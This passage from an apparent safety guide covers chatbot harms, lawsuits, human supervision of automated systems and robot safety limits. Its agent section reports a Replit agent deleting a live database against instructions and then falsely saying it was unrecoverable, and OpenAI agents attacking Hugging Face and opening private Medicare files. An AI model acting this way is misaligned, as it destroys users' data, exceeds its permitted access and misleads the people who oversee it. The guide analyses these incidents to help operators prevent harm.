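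OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release, even when the model's metrics are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A school that had tried ChatGPT the week before and recommended it to pupils would have had no warning that the model had changed.

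### Children and AI toys

Children are more likely than adults to believe a confident answer and less likely to recognise a dangerous one. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published tests of toys that use chatbots to talk with children. Its testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and adult subjects, and kept some conversations going longer than a quick demonstration would.

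The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find dangerous objects in a home and discussed sexual subjects in detail. The toys generally handled short exchanges better than long ones, the same weakness OpenAI had described in August. PIRG's testers were adults, so the results show what a toy could say to a child but don't show that any child was hurt. Adults looking for failures may also push a toy further than most children would, although children can be very persistent.

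FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale later that month. A review that short could have fixed the answers PIRG reported, but it could hardly have covered the months of conversation a child might have with a favourite toy.

Parents can't be expected to catch everything. They may approve a toy after hearing it tell one bedtime story and then leave it in the child's room. For general chatbots, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for parental controls, and the company now sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use. These measures help only if the parent has set them up and the software detects the danger.

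### The wrongful-death lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. These cases contain the most detailed public accounts of how such harm might happen, but most of the details are allegations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and encouraged him, although he had repeatedly made his intentions clear. They also allege that OpenAI chose not to block conversations about self-harm, even though it blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

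In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, Adam's father estimates that his son mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times over seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. ChatGPT's count alone does not separate encouragement from referrals to a hotline, so a court would have to read the messages to tell them apart.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company also argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, that he had reported suicidal thoughts from age 11, and that he told ChatGPT people had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act. The full logs are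 sealed, so outsiders can't judge which side describes them more fairly.

Terms of service are a poor safeguard, however a court interprets them, because a person in crisis will not check them before typing. An operator should assume that some users will ask for exactly what the terms forbid, and should test how the system responds.

Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order, grouped Raine with similar suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. One of these cases concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who began using ChatGPT in 2023, partly for schoolwork, and whose father recalled that the family "were not worried".

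The central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but families suing over a service would generally have to show that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also told a Florida federal court in October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting, that a chatbot can't be a product.

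In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn users. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) says the judge ruled that the chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by lawyers, treats that question as still open. The lawyers' reading is safer, because the judge was only deciding whether the case could go ahead. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.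 By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, played the part of Gavalas's wife, drew him into a delusion about secret missions and encouraged his suicide. Google responded that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and return to the delusion in the next.

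Eight state attorneys general took another approach in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Because these allegations concern what the company told the public, the states may not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

These cases can't show how often chatbots cause such harm, because lawyers choose the strongest cases and the public never sees most conversations. An operator can still use the cases to find hazards.

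### How many users are at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to

**0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week**

The weekly figures measure how many users need help, not how many were harmed by ChatGPT. Many of these users would have had suicidal thoughts without it. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. The weekly figures can't be added into a yearly total because the same person may appear in many weeks.

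The estimate is also rough. OpenAI warns that its detection system can't find such rare conversations without some false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose the true share is 0.1%, and the system detects 90% of those users but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of all users, or 1.2 million people, and 40% of the flags would be false. The true number would be 800,000. OpenAI also expects the estimates to change as its methods improve.

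To estimate harm, an operator would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so it would be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people. Not every poor reply would lead to an injury, either. The right answer can also be uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

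Chatbots also help some people. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Eight weeks after the trial began, the symptoms of users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a greater improvement than among people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is better evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones. Comparing users with people on a waiting list also doesn't show whether the chatbot worked better than other forms of regular attention would have.

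Maples and colleagues published a survey in 2024 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use Replika, and the survey can't show what would have happened without it. Still, an operator who ends every conversation that mentions suicide may take away something that was helping. The chatbot needs to respond well to these users and connect them with people who can do more.

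### When the system acts by itself

An agent can cause harm without persuading anyone. If it deletes a patient's record, the patient does not have to read, believe or do anything. The size of the damage then depends heavily on how long the mistake goes unnoticed:

**errors waiting to be found = errors per day × days until someone notices**

If an agent makes two mistakes a day, someone who checks its work every evening has two to correct, but someone who checks once a month has about 60.

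In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an agent from the company Replit to build an app. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin noticed soon afterwards because he was working on the app himself. The agent then falsely told him that the data could not be restored. The loss could have been permanent if he had believed it, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

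The deletion mainly harmed Lemkin, who lost working time and had a fright. The same mistake in a clinic's appointment system could leave patients without treatment. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones.

Discovery can take longer when the affected people don't know that an agent is running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's incident report and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about this incident in their lawsuits, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous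 agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The public learned about it only in September. Opening a file does not change it, so a check for damaged or missing records would find nothing wrong. The loss of privacy also can't be reversed by restoring a backup, as the deletion of a database can.

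After an incident like this, the operator should find out which files the agent opened, whose information they contained and whether any copies remain. That requires a record of what the agent read as well as what it changed, because an operator who logs only changes could miss the whole incident.

### Hazard questions for chatbots and agents

The care home's hazard list was based on a robot's route through a building. The operator of a chatbot or an agent can instead trace each output to the person who reads it or the record it changes. Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that answers questions about medicines and can order or cancel repeat prescriptions.

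| Question | Possible answers for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Who may be using it? | Patients, carers, a teenager on a parent's account, someone who is confused or suicidal |
| What might they do on its word? | Stop a medicine, double a dose, combine two medicines, put off calling a doctor |
| What can it change? | Prescriptions, delivery addresses, the notes that pharmacists read |
| Who would notice? | A pharmacist who reviews cancellations, or the patient when the tablets run out |

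The first answer should come from records of real use, because people use general chatbots for purposes their makers did not plan. OpenAI admitted after the April update that it had not focused enough on how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A pharmacy may find that people contact its assistant at three in the morning because nobody else is awake.

For the second question, the operator should consider the worst thing a trusting user might do after a wrong answer, including nothing at all. The third should cover everything the assistant's account can reach, not just the jobs the pharmacy has in mind. If the account can edit every patient's prescriptions, a mistake in one conversation could affect somebody who has never visited the website. (What permissions to give an agent, and which actions need approval, are separate decisions.)

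The answer to the fourth question should include a person's name and a time. Suppose the assistant handles 400 prescription changes a day and wrongly cancels 0.5% of them, or two a day. If nobody checks the cancellations and patients notice only when their tablets run out after 20 days, about 40 prescriptions will have been wrongly cancelled by the time the first patient calls. A pharmacist who reviewed every cancellation the same evening would find that day's two errors.

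Bad advice is harder to notice because it leaves no cancelled order to review. If a pharmacy patient stops taking a tablet because of a chatbot's wrong answer, nobody may notice until she is ill, and her doctor may never learn that she asked a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one attempt to involve other people, an optional feature that lets adults name someone the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The feature does not help users who have not named anyone.

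## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

A pharmacist who reviews the day's cancelled prescriptions has hours to correct a mistake, while a person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds. Before the harm happens, both must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act.

### Four tasks and one deadline

A supervisor who fails at any of the four tasks stops nothing, so the chances multiply:

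**share of bad outputs caught = notices × understands × decides correctly × acts in time**

A supervisor who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the four tasks catches 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the bad outputs. This share is *c* in the earlier formula for expected harm. If she has no way to stop the system, her success rate at the last task is zero, so *c* is also zero, however closely she watches.

On the road, the time a supervisor has to step in depends on the car's speed. At 40 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in 1.5 seconds, roughly the time an alert driver needs to see a hazard and brake. A driver who first has to look up and work out what is happening might need 3 seconds, in which the car covers 54 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead and the car needs 23 metres to stop once it starts braking. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops with 10 metres to spare, while one who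 takes 3 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 34 mph.

If *d* is the distance to the hazard, *v* the speed and *b* how hard the car brakes, then

**time available = d ÷ v − v ÷ (2 × b)**

The first term is the time until the car reaches the hazard, and the second allows for the braking distance. In the example, the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which leaves 60 ÷ 17.9 − 17.9 ÷ 14, or about 2.1 seconds.

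Someone supervising an automated car has a harder job than an ordinary driver, because she must also judge whether the car will deal with the hazard itself. She can't tell whether it will brake until it should already have started, and waiting to find out uses up part of her 2.1 seconds.

### Why attention fades when a system is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. People also lose skills they don't use, so supervisors are out of practice when they have to take over, usually in harder conditions than normal.

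Later research found the same pattern in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Researchers call it "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

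Improving a system can reduce harm by less than an operator expects, because the supervisor may pay less attention once mistakes become rare. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 90% of them, which leaves one. An update cuts the mistakes to one a year, but the supervisor gets bored and now catches only half. The number of uncaught mistakes has then only halved, even though the car makes a tenth as many.

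A supervisor who is watching the road can still fail to prevent a crash. In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, and the car did not respond. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. They had noticed it but expected the car to handle it.

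Requiring approval before each action gives the supervisor more time, but she may still defer to the system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%. An operator can reduce this effect by asking supervisors to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

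A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands from a coding agent may click "accept" on the 201st before she has finished reading it.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did in the last seconds:

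| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
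| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car detected her early enough to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

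The software did not brake hard because Uber had limited its braking. If avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited for one second. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It expected the safety driver to take over in a real emergency, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

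Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the safety driver was the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

She looked down repeatedly during the trip, for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

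The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from where it hit the woman. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second and could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. By the formula, an attentive driver had 74 ÷ 20 − 20 ÷ 18, or about 2.6 seconds, to start braking in time to avoid the crash. The NTSB allowed 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, and concluded overall that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

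Visual Expert, a commentator's website, disputes this conclusion. It argues that some normal drivers would have hit her too, and that investigators who know how an event ended tend to blame the last person involved. Some drivers might have needed more than 2.6 seconds to recognise an unexpected pedestrian at night. But a driver who started braking 3 seconds after the curve would have hit her at about 27 mph instead of 39, which would have improved her chances of surviving.

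The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining driver took over the second person's job of logging events, which a tablet had made easier, but using the tablet meant looking away from the road. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had given this driver an award for her performance a few months before the crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

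When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept human supervisors in its cars but changed their working conditions. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted drivers when they looked away for several seconds and reported the lapse to their managers.

### Avride's crashes with supervisors aboard

A supervisor who watches the road may still react too slowly to prevent a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which runs self-driving cars in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury. In every crash, Avride's software was driving and a supervisor was in the driver's seat.

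NHTSA does not mention in its summary whether any of the supervisors tried to intervene. This does not prove that they did nothing, because someone describing a crash may report what the car did and leave out a late grab at the wheel.

In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles and partly explained why its supervisors had not prevented the crashes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company states that its cars could swerve or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, which left the supervisor with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". If so, more attentive supervisors would not have prevented those crashes. Avride says it fixed the fault with software updates between January and April 2026. It then began adding a collision warning for supervisors, in case the fault returned.

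But in some of the crashes that NHTSA's staff watched on video, the cars failed to slow for stopped vehicles or struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A supervisor can usually see such an obstacle for longer than a swerve lasts. The supervisors may have expected the car to stop, as the people in the test-track experiment did, or traffic may have hidden the obstacle until late. Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that most of its cars were travelling slowly and that other road users set off many of the crashes.

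These crashes also can't show how often Avride's supervisors succeed, because there is no crash to report when a supervisor takes over in time. The supervisors caught about 91% of the dangerous mistakes if they prevented 160 other crashes, but only 20% if they prevented four. Avride reviewed its records of takeovers and near misses before the recall, but its recall report gives no totals. An operator should keep these records from the first day.

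### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School after an AI system mistook a bag of crisps in his hand for a gun. The school system's reviewers had already recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway.

The system, made by a company called Omnilert, searches images from the schools' security cameras for possible guns. Trained safety staff are supposed to review each alert and then either cancel it or notify the police. The school system's timeline, which East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* published, shows where this process broke down:

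- At 7:04 p.m. the system sent the alert.
- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police employee had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation didn't stop this. According to The Banner, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

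The safety staff assessed the alert and made the right decision within two minutes, but their decision did not reach the principal, who was about to act. She had been sent the alert only for her awareness, but it gave her everything she needed to call the police. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

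In November 2026, Allen and three friends who were with him sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. They allege that all four were handcuffed, and that Omnilert's own staff reviewed the image and approved the alert before forwarding it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. If so, the first people to check the alert missed the error and the second caught it. The plaintiffs also allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, but the inspector general found that she had not seen the cancellation. Omnilert replied that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations.

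Cancelling an alert could change the original message, so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the image. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year.

The reviewers can also correct only false alarms. If the system misses a gun, it sends no alert, so they have nothing to review. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that a county councilman raised this point after learning that Omnilert had failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. Anyone who supervises a system only through its alerts cannot catch errors that produce no alert.

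### How many vehicles one remote helper can assist

Remote assistance has the same gap, because a distant helper responds only when a vehicle asks. It also has a limit on volume. The share of the helper's time that requests take up is

**busy share = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

Suppose one helper looks after 20 vehicles, each of which sends 1.2 requests an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes. That makes 24 requests and 48 minutes of work an hour, so she is busy 80% of the time.

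She has 12 minutes to spare, but vehicles still wait because requests arrive at random, and some come while she is handling another. In a standard queueing model, the average wait is about three and a half minutes. That's acceptable for a car parked at the kerb but not for one stopped across a junction or on a railway crossing.

If the requests double, she gets 96 minutes of work every hour and the queue grows. The queue stops growing only because stuck vehicles send no new requests. In the same model, seven or eight of the 20 vehicles are then stuck at any moment, and the average wait is more than 13 minutes.

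Operators can shorten the waits by pooling their helpers. If ten helpers share 200 vehicles, a request waits only when all ten are busy, and the average wait under normal conditions falls below half a minute. But pooling does not help when the whole fleet meets the same problem. If requests double everywhere, about 75 of the 200 vehicles will be stuck.

This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about a third of the city and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

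Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution when the fleet was small. Waymo later said it was adapting the procedure to the fleet's current size and giving the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. These changes reduce the queue by removing some human checks, so the software has to be right more often.

An operator should have enough helpers for the worst hour it can foresee, such as during a power cut or a storm. It should also know what a vehicle does while waiting for a helper, because the vehicle's automatic fallback has to keep people safe until someone answers.

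### Evidence that supervision works

Supervisors prevent harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues at Waymo, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove in Arizona with trained supervisors aboard. It reports 18 actual collisions or other contacts, mostly from those miles, and 29 more in simulations of what would have happened if the supervisors had not taken over. By that count, the supervisors prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%.

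The 62% is a rough estimate. It depends on Waymo's simulation of how its cars and other road users would have behaved, and it covers cars from 2019. Some of the remaining contacts, such as another driver hitting the car from behind, may also have been impossible for any supervisor to prevent.

The Tempe safety driver could take control quickly, but only when something prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car's software sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and she took over within 3 seconds.

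In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts required a call to the police, according to The Banner. Human reviewers kept nearly all of the alerts from leading to a police visit. If the system had called the police automatically, armed officers might have rushed to schools thousands of times.

These cases suggest what a supervisor needs:

A supervisor has to learn about a problem early enough to act on it. The alarm in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to help. If an operator can't provide an earlier warning, the operator should slow the machine down or require approval before it acts.

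If fewer than 1% of a gun-detection system's alerts are serious, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every real gun the system detected. A lawyer for the Baltimore County students says the system there produces 12 false positives a day. Making it less sensitive would reduce false positives but could cause it to miss more guns, so the operator has to choose how many of each error to accept.

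A supervisor must be able to stop the system without asking permission or fearing for her job, and other people must not be able to restart the action by accident. The Kenwood reviewers could cancel an alert but could not prevent a colleague from acting on it.

**Attention checks.** Cameras can detect a driver looking at her phone, as Uber's did after 2018, but not one who is looking at an obstacle and assumes the car will stop. Operators therefore also need short shifts, regular breaks and practice at taking over.

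A supervisor also needs controls. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. A passenger may see the car heading for a barrier and know what it should do, but she can't take over the driving.

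The lack of a steering wheel does not by itself make the Cybercab more dangerous than a driverless taxi that has one. Passengers aren't expected to supervise either car, and someone who grabs the wheel in a panic could cause a crash. But Tesla can't count on the passenger as a safeguard, so the car's software and automatic fallback have to handle every emergency.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human supervision a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The developer has to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risk and circumstances, supervisors must be able to:

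- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

These requirements closely match noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. A separate article requires the operator to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

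The law does not generally require a person to approve every output or watch the system constantly. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

The requirement about over-reliance is the weakest part. Knowing about over-reliance did not necessarily protect the experienced radiologists from it, and drivers who know they should watch the road still stop paying attention. An operator could satisfy the wording of the requirement by giving its supervisors a training session, even if they caught no more errors than before.

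These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 does not directly apply to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle laws.

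### Measuring what a supervisor catches

An operator can test its supervisors by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. The screeners know that a planted image may appear at any time, which also gives them a reason to keep looking.

Over several months, the pharmacy could add 50 wrong cancellations to the list its pharmacist reviews, making sure none affects a real patient. If she catches 41, her catch rate is 82%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones and come at the end of a shift as well as the beginning. They should also be rare, because a pharmacist who sees an error every ten minutes will stay more alert than one who sees two a day.

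For cars and robots, the operator should run the test in a simulator or on a closed track and record the time between the fault and the supervisor's response. An average can hide dangerous delays. If half the responses take 1 second and half take 3, the average is 2 seconds, but a supervisor who has 2.1 seconds to respond would be too late half the time.

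## Limits and stopping rules that work when no one is watching

Good limits on an unsupervised system restrict the harm an unexpected output can do, so safety doesn't depend on the operator having thought of every output in advance. For example, a lid on Mrs Clarke's cup prevents most scalds, so the care home doesn't have to predict how the robot might spill the tea.

The operator of a robot should consider five kinds of limit, in this order: keep people away from the robot, reduce its speed and force, narrow the conditions in which it runs, check each action with a separate and simpler component, and decide what it does when it can't continue safely. The later limits need more things to work at the moment of danger. A locked door protects people even if the robot's camera and software both fail, while a program that checks the robot's movements needs a working sensor and computer and a correct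 rule.

Every limit also makes the system less useful. A robot behind a locked door can't bring anyone tea.

### Keeping people at a safe distance

Factories traditionally put robots behind fences, which are dependable but prevent people and robots from sharing a job. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four alternatives from a specification by the International Organization for Standardization: the robot stands still while a person is close, a person guides it by hand, it keeps a minimum distance from people, or it moves too gently to injure anyone. Only the last allows a moving robot to touch a person.

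A robot that keeps its distance has to start stopping early, because it needs time to react and brake while the person keeps walking. Engineers call the distance it needs the "protective separation distance":

**separation distance = person's approach + robot's travel before braking + braking distance + margins**

The safety distance must include how far the person can move toward the robot before it stands still. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), if no sensor measures her speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when she is less than half a metre away. The higher figure allows for a reaching hand, which moves faster than a walking body.

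Suppose a robot arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds she covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 while braking. With 0.20 metres for sensor errors and the length of her reach, the total is

**0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres**

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement, so delays in the robot's response increase it considerably. If a camera and an AI model took 0.5 seconds to detect her instead of 0.1, the distance would nearly double to 2.13 metres.

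The calculated distance is too short if a person approaches faster, or the robot stops more slowly, than assumed. For a child running at 3 metres per second, it would be 1.65 metres. Worn brakes and heavy loads increase the stopping time. ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place safety sensors, therefore uses the longest of ten measured response times instead of the average, according to Motion and Mechatronics. An operator should measure with the heaviest load the robot will carry and measure again as the machine ages.

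A robot that stopped for every passer-by would get little done, so many installations add an outer zone where it only slows down. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one in which the speed falls steadily as the person gets closer:

**speed = full speed × (d − d₀) ÷ (d₁ − d₀)**

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ is the edge of the stopping zone and d₁ is the edge of the outer zone. If the zones end at 1.09 and 2.09 metres, the robot moves at half speed when someone is 1.59 metres away.

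These zones take up floor space and slow the work. They also rule out some jobs, because a robot that stays 1.09 metres from everyone can't hand someone a cup of tea.

### Reducing speed and force

A robot that has to come within reach must move slowly enough that a collision won't injure anyone. Under the specification, the energy that passes to the person must stay below a threshold, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. The earlier formula for the energy of a collision then gives a speed limit:

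**highest speed = √(2 × energy limit ÷ m), where m = (m₁ × m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)**

Suppose the limit for a blow to the chest is 1.6 joules, and the moving part of the arm has a mass of 10 kilograms and the chest 40 kilograms. Then m is 8 kilograms and the highest allowed speed is 0.63 metres per second. The walking humanoid in the earlier example hit an adult with about 42 joules, or 26 times that limit. A face tolerates much less than a chest, so the care home should also choose a route that keeps the arm away from Mrs Clarke's head.

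Slowing down reduces the separation distance too. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot arm in the example needs 0.69 metres instead of 1.09.

Speed limits can make work slower than it needs to be. Bricher and Müller write that factories often apply the slowest permitted speed across the whole workspace, even where a collision is unlikely. They let a robot arm speed up when an AI model using a camera detected nobody nearby, and it finished a screw-driving task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety technology. They tested only one task with few people, and their system is not certified. For most operators, working up to 15% faster would be a poor reason to make safety depend on an AI model recognising a hand.

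Limits on a robot's speed and force should be built into the motors or their controller, where they hold whatever the planner outputs. The model may not follow an instruction to move gently.

### Which robots the standards cover

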